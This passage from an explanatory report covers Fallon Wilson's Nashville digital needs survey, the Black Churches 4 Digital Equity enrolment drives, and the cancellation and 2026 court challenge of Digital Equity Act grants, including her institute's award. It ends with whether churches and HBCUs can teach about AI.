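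Publishing the data would settle most of these questions. Democracy Fund's *National Black Tech Ecosystem Association* lists a "national public data archive" among the intended results of the institute's work. It also shows that the association Wilson announced in 2020 does business as the research institute, so the two are one organisation. Houston has its own equity index, and City of Houston's *One Complete Houston* explains the tool for about eight pages before giving the detailed results.

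### The Nashville survey

Wilson's better-documented research is a 2021 survey of digital needs in Nashville, which she led with Samantha Perez of the Nashville Area Chamber of Commerce. The other two organisers were Hasina Mohyuddin, a researcher at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College, and Pearl Amanfu, who worked in the city's technology department. Wilson had co-chaired the group that wrote the city's "smart city" plan, which had called for such a survey.

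During the pandemic the city's schools gave out about 71,000 laptops and 17,000 mobile hotspots. Wilson told Commons' *Nashville's Quest for Broadband Equity* that people saw why children needed help but "didn't understand why we need to help their parents, too". The four women needed $170,000, and for seven months they got mostly refusals, including from Comcast and Amazon. Sharon (2021) reports in *'We all screamed.'* that Google Fiber then made a small donation and that the Frist Foundation, a Nashville charity, covered the rest in November 2020. The city also credits the Nashville Public Education Foundation as a funder.

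The survey ran from April to June 2021 in seven languages. The team mailed invitations to a random sample of homes and gave everyone else a separate public link. It also offered paper forms and telephone lines. Field workers with tablets and gift cards recruited people of colour, whom the survey oversampled. At Wilson's suggestion, respondents named their nearest cross streets so that the team could estimate where connections were missing. Mohyuddin's team also interviewed about 45 nonprofits and ran focus groups with residents.

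Metro Nashville's *Metro Digital Inclusion Plan 2023* (2023) gives the main results:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| The internet is very important in my life | 89.7% |
| I do not use the internet at all | 18.3% |
| I lack sufficient internet access and devices | 15.6% |
| I share a device | 20.3% |
| Internet service costs too much | 55.7% |
| I do not know of any low-cost option | 62.5% |
| Language is a barrier (Hispanic respondents only) | 17.7% |

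The 62.5 percent figure is probably the most useful result for policy. People cannot sign up for discounted service they have not heard of, and telling them about it costs little compared with laying cable.

The share of people who are offline, 18.3 percent, is very high for a prosperous city when Pew's national estimate for 2021 was 7 percent of adults, probably because the organisers sought out disconnected people. They hoped for 5,000 responses, but the city's summaries do not give the number received or show whether analysts weighted the answers to match the population. Metro Nashville's *About the Nashville Digital Inclusion Needs Assessment* links to the response data, so other researchers can check. They could also compare the random sample with the public responses, if the data show which link each person used.

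Vanderbilt University's *2021 Nashville Poll Methods Report* (2021) describes a conventional poll from the same spring as Wilson's survey, with a weighted, representative sample of 1,006 adults. The poll was in English only, and 978 people answered online. It would give a better estimate of what share of the city holds an opinion, but it would miss many of the people Wilson wanted to hear from. Her survey is stronger evidence about which barriers disconnected residents face than about how many residents are disconnected.

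### Effects on city policy

The survey did influence the city government. According to the city's digital inclusion plan, the survey was the first step in preparing the plan, and the city appointed its first digital inclusion officer "as a result of the survey". Amanfu took the post, which Comcast helped pay for after refusing to fund the survey. The city has since set up a telephone line for people who need low-cost internet, a computer or training, and Metro Nashville describes a programme to train nonprofit staff as "digital navigators" who help residents get online.

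Wilson's team had ties to the city government that an outside group would lack. Amanfu already worked for the city, and the city's chief information officer, Keith Durbin, sat on the survey's advisory group. As a result, the city was ready to use the survey's findings before they came in.

No city is known to have changed a policy because of its grade in the index. Nashville published the first version of its plan in February 2023, two months before the index launched, and a later revision does not mention the index. A city might have used its report without saying so, but the institute has not publicly claimed that any did.

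The institute's own figures are weak evidence of effects. Besides its fellows' confidence, the institute reported to MIT Solve that 88 percent of the group it worked with in the four cities thought Black tech ecosystems were necessary for future Black prosperity. These people had joined a project to build such ecosystems, so their agreement is unsurprising. A second round of grades would be better evidence because it could at least show whether conditions in a city had improved.

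The same application proposed an automated tool, the #BlackTechFutures Data Project, that would continuously collect Black residents' opinions on technology in their cities. Officials could use it to ask residents, for example, how to spend federal broadband money in poor Black neighbourhoods. The institute said it would build the tool if MIT Solve selected it. Whether the institute did so is unconfirmed, and neither Wilson's 2023 essay nor the announcement of the index mentions the tool. An automated tool would have trouble reaching people without internet access, whom the Nashville team had tried to reach with paper forms, telephones and field workers.

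## Black churches, Black colleges and federal money for internet access

To reach people without internet access across the country, Wilson relies on individuals and institutions that already have ties to them. In her 2022 interview with The Plug, she named three "pillars" of a Black tech future: HBCUs, faith-based institutions, and Black women, including Black trans women.

### The three pillars

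Wilson bases much of her case for churches on history. She told Batey, a writer for the AFRO newspaper, that HBCUs, credit unions and some banks came out of Black churches, so churches can lead on internet access too. Black denominations did found several HBCUs, but white missionaries and state governments founded many others.

Wilson told Code for America that anyone who wants a movement that includes Black people has to go to Black churches, "even if they're not literate about AI". Churches have members, meeting rooms and a weekly audience. In an interview with The Washington Informer, she called Black churches a "counter public space" where Black people learned how to live and lead in a country that did not want them.

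Wilson also wants preachers, who explain difficult ideas through stories every week, to use stories to explain technology. On the podcast *Building Black Tech Futures with Dr. Fallon Wilson*, she cited Ida B. Wells, the journalist who collected data on lynchings, as proof that Black people have always used new tools to tell their story and expose injustice.

Wilson credits HBCUs with creating the Black middle class. She thinks they are well placed to lead on technology ethics because they have always taught students harmed by unjust systems. But she told The Plug that both HBCUs and churches "have to be re-engineered for this new world of automation". She did not describe the changes in detail.

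Wilson wants more Black women to lead organisations, and counted only three in charge of state or territorial broadband offices. Ananda Leeke, MMTC's chief social media officer, told Word In Black that Black women already control household spending and serve as caregivers, tutors and teachers. By 2023 Wilson had founded Sistas 4 Digital Equity, according to Network X Americas.

The pillars sometimes conflict, since some Black churches refuse to ordain women and many do not accept trans people. One of the church campaign's founding partners, the Fellowship of Affirming Ministries, welcomes LGBTQ people, but Wilson has not explained how trans women would fare in a movement that meets in less welcoming churches.

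### Black Churches 4 Digital Equity

When the pandemic closed church buildings, pastors moved services online and found that many members could not join. Wilson, who sat on her Nashville church's council, gave the example of "Deacon Montgomery", whose flip phone could not handle video meetings. In May 2021 MMTC and six Black church nonprofits launched Black Churches 4 Broadband, which later became Black Churches 4 Digital Equity. The groups wanted Congress to create a permanent internet subsidy, and congregations emailed, tweeted and phoned to ask for one.

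Wilson told Batey that the campaign led Congress to pass the Emergency Broadband Benefit, but Congress created that temporary subsidy in December 2020, five months before the campaign began. It is more plausible that the coalition helped bring about its successor, the Affordable Connectivity Program, which Congress created in November 2021. The programme gave eligible households $30 a month towards their internet bill and a one-time discount of up to $100 on a device.

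The coalition then held enrolment drives. Its toolkit, Black Churches 4 Digital Equity's *The Inaugural 2024 Juneteenth National Digital Equity Bible Study* (2024), gives the following figures:

| Year | Events | People reached in person | Applications submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 events | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2023 | Events in 15 cities across 13 states | 6,950 | Not given |

In 2022 the drives produced one application for every two people who attended, a good rate for any outreach campaign. But 1,000 applications is very few compared with the 22 million people who, by Wilson's count, were using the subsidy when it ended. In 2023 the coalition reached an estimated 100,000 people by email, but an email is much weaker evidence that someone was helped than a completed application.

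The subsidy ended on June 1, 2024, because Congress did not renew its funding. Wilson complained that churches had spent two years signing people up and now had to "unsign" them. The churches had persuaded people to take on a monthly bill, and some of those people could no longer afford it.

The money also went to internet companies, which gained customers. Wilson warned HBCUs that a company may make a gift partly to impress its investors, and churches have similar reasons for caution. The toolkit praises Comcast's "Lift Zones", which are free internet sites in churches and community centres. Comcast also funded the fellowship behind The Washington Informer's favourable article on the coalition. The partnership may still be worthwhile, but a church that depends on a provider will find it harder to complain about its prices.

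On June 19, 2024, Juneteenth, the holiday that marks the end of slavery, the coalition held its first national digital equity Bible study at Greater Grace Temple in Detroit and on Zoom. Hundreds of people took part. By then the coalition had more than 400 church leaders and had worked with 50 churches and church nonprofits in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

The lesson starts from the statement in the Letter of James that faith without works is dead. It includes Wilson's stories of the sleeping car porters and the Montgomery bus boycott, followed by a question about what the congregation could do locally. The congregation also recites a litany, a prayer that includes broadband statistics.

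The toolkit's advice depends on a church's resources. A small church could share its Wi-Fi in the evenings and put notices in its newsletter. One with some volunteers could open a computer lab or collect used laptops, and a large one could train members as digital navigators. This advice is the nearest thing to a plan for the "re-engineering" Wilson called for.

Some of the teaching material is unreliable. The toolkit compares the 50 percent of Black workers with limited or no digital skills with "66% of all workers", which would make Black workers better off than average. The 66 percent is almost certainly the share of all workers who do have the skills. The lesson also repeats the story that Harriet Tubman followed signs on quilts as she led people out of slavery, but historians have found no good evidence for it. Teaching through memorable stories can spread mistakes as well as facts,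 which is a concern for lessons on AI because it is a harder subject than broadband.

### How federal money was meant to reach local groups

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, divides BEAD money among the states. Each state then pays companies or other organisations to build networks where service is missing. A church that wanted to teach computer classes could at most receive money left over after construction.

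The Digital Equity Act was a better fit. It paid for state plans, then set aside $1.44 billion in "capacity" grants for states, which could pass money to local groups, and $1.25 billion in "competitive" grants for which nonprofits and other bodies could apply directly. Wilson told Word In Black that the coalition's churches and nonprofits would all apply to their states. Her institute applied for a competitive grant, and the process had five steps:

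1. NTIA opened applications in July 2024, more than two and a half years after Congress passed the Act.
2. Groups proposed projects for the Act's "covered populations", which include poor, rural, older and disabled people, veterans and members of racial or ethnic minorities. More than 700 applicants asked for over $6.5 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves $369 Million in Digital Equity Grants*.
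3. NTIA recommended 24 projects on January 6, 2025, and 41 more later that month, so fewer than one applicant in ten succeeded.
4. Officials reviewed each budget and issued a grant agreement.
5. The group carried out the project and drew the federal money.

Small organisations face financial barriers even if they win a grant. eCivis' *Grant Details* says recipients of the competitive grants must contribute a match, in cash or in kind. The Act normally limited the federal share to 90 percent of a project's cost, so a $12 million grant would need about $1.3 million from elsewhere. A church could count donated rooms towards this, but a research institute with few assets would have to find partners or donors.

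Many federal grants also repay costs only after a group has spent the money. A group running a four-year, $12 million project would spend about $250,000 a month. If repayment took two months, the group would need $500,000 in hand, almost as much as the Kauffman and Mozilla grants to Wilson's institute combined.

BEAD originally required network builders to obtain a letter of credit for a quarter of the award, meaning a bank had to promise to pay that amount if the builder failed. NTIA allowed alternatives in 2023 after small providers objected. The original rule would have made it hard for a church to build a neighbourhood network, but would not have affected one that wanted to run classes. Dominique Grant-King, an Atlanta minister in the coalition, told The Washington Informer that bias in lending, grants and philanthropy keeps Black and brown organisations out of this work.

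### The cancelled award

Wilson's institute was among the first 24 recommended projects and was to receive nearly $12 million over four years. *Digital Equity Advocates Rally to Restore Funds, Sustain Their Work* (Hendrix, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

The institute planned to work with HBCUs and Black churches in nine states, Washington, D.C. and the US Virgin Islands. It would set up digital hubs with fast internet, computers and shared workspaces. It would also offer beginner to advanced technology courses, hold events to connect people with technology, and help participants find jobs. The project would have been the first large test of Wilson's idea that churches and Black colleges can lead this work together.

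On May 8, 2025, President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that he was ending the Digital Equity Act programme immediately. He called it "RACIST and ILLEGAL" and promised "No more woke handouts based on race!" The Commerce Department sent termination letters to some recipients the next day. On May 20, an NTIA official notified Wilson in a one-sentence email that the government had terminated all competitive and capacity grants except those to Native entities, which were under legal review.

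The institute probably never had a signed grant. Foretek (2026) reports in *Judge Doubts Need For Discovery In Digital Equity Suit* that the government had issued only one competitive grant, to the National Digital Inclusion Alliance (NDIA), a nonprofit that supports local digital skills programmes. The other recommended groups were still waiting for their grant paperwork. They had little legal recourse because an agency has wide discretion before it issues a grant agreement.

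Wilson told Hendrix that she felt sad because the decision confirmed for her that "our country does not love Black people". *Trump Cuts Digital Equity Act Funding* (Katsha, 2025) quotes a LinkedIn post in which she wrote that she had spent months grieving. She also wrote that conservative media had distorted her work and that her organisation had appeared on a list from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body.

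She said the institute would scale down, look for foundation money and carry on. She was encouraged by recognition at the 2025 AI for Good Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. But she expected fundraising to be hard and feared that even allies in the field might not stand up for a project like hers.

### The constitutional argument

The administration argued that the Act was unconstitutional because it counted members of racial minorities as a covered population. Senator Ted Cruz had made the same objection in November 2024, saying that NTIA's use of race violated the Fifth Amendment. US courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that classify people by race, which means the government must show a compelling reason for the classification and use it no more than necessary. The administration's lawyers said Congress had not identified specific discrimination in the broadband industry that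 would justify the classification. They also relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against affirmative action in university admissions.

NDIA, which had lost a grant of $25.7 million, sued on October 7, 2025. National Digital Inclusion Alliance's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2025) makes three main arguments:

- **Separation of powers.** Congress created the programme and ordered the Commerce Department to run it, so a president cannot repeal it. If one provision is unconstitutional, courts normally remove that provision and leave the rest in force.
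- **Procedure.** The Act allows the department to end a grant only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and only with evidence that the recipient has broken its commitments. The termination letter offered no such evidence and no right of appeal.
- **Open access.** More than 80 percent of Americans belong to at least one covered population, the Act bans discrimination, and no project has to serve a racial minority.

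The argument about open access is the weakest. Suppose two 40-year-olds, one Black and one White, live in the same city, earn good salaries and have no disability, language barrier or military service. The Act covers only the Black resident, solely because of race. That doesn't support Trump's claim that the whole programme is a racial handout, since seven of the eight categories have nothing to do with race.

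On July 15, 2026, Judge John D. Bates refused to dismiss the lawsuit, writing that a president cannot cancel a law because he disagrees with Congress's policy. But he also held that the racial category was unconstitutional and struck it from the Act. Route Fifty's *Judge reinstates digital equity grants* (2026) quotes him as writing that the Act "straightforwardly categorizes members of certain races" as covered.

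The government's lawyer had already told the court that the administration would run the programme if the racial category were removed. This undermines the decision to cancel everything, because the administration could have dropped the category in May 2025 and kept the grants. In *Federal court permits litigation seeking reinstatement*, the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents NDIA, welcomes the programme's return but argues that removing the category will make racial disparities harder to address.

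### The money in late 2026

NDIA and the government have paused the case while NTIA restarts the competitive programme. In October the government told the court that it was on track to open a new funding round in December (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA ‘On Track’ for December Digital Equity Funding Round*). NDIA must apply again and will not automatically get its old award back, according to KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*. Wilson's institute, which was at an earlier stage, would presumably have to apply again too.

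A new application from the institute could still succeed, but the institute would have to justify its project on grounds other than race. HBCUs and Black churches can serve people who qualify because they are poor, old, disabled or rural, and home internet access differs more by income than by race. Wilson told The Washington Informer in 2024 that there is "no digital equity without racial equity", but the new programme will be based on the opposite assumption.

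The $1.44 billion for states is in a worse position. NDIA's lawsuit does not cover it, and the Justice Department told Congress early in 2026 that it considered those grants illegal too. In June, NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, declined to tell a House committee what would happen to the grants. Churches that planned to apply to their states still have no clear source of money.

About $21 billion, half of the BEAD fund, remained after the states' first plans, partly because the administration had told states to favour the cheapest technology over fibre. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that NTIA announced another construction round in September for places that earlier plans had missed. NTIA had held sessions in the spring on other uses, including digital skills and devices, but had still not issued rules for them. Some senators want to spend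 part of the money on farm technology, so churches and colleges will have competition even if the rules allow their projects.

### Churches and HBCUs as AI teachers

Wilson's coalition has shown that churches can help people fill in forms for an internet subsidy. Teaching people about AI is a different task, and the 2024 toolkit has little material for it. The toolkit mentions AI in a prayer and in a summary of Wilson's essay, but has no lesson on using a chatbot, checking its answers or recognising a deepfake.

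Church attendance has also fallen. Pew Research Center found that 46 percent of Black Protestants attended services at least monthly in 2022, down from 61 percent in 2019, though many now watch online. Younger Black adults attend less than older ones. This is a serious problem for a plan to teach a whole community, but a smaller one for Wilson's immediate aim, because the older people who still come to church are more likely to be offline, while teenagers are already using chatbots.

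The Christian polling firm Barna Group reported in 2025 that nearly a third of US adults considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. The survey covered adults in general, so it is weak evidence about Black churchgoers. Still, it gives clergy a reason to learn about AI, since some of their members may be asking a chatbot the questions they once brought to church.

HBCUs have more technical expertise. In 2025, for example, Howard University in Washington and Google announced a collection of about 600 hours of African American English speech, intended to make voice recognition software more accurate for Black speakers. Howard owns the recordings and controls who may use them, the kind of terms Wilson wants colleges to insist on. But Howard is a major research university, and most HBCUs are closer to Stillman's size.
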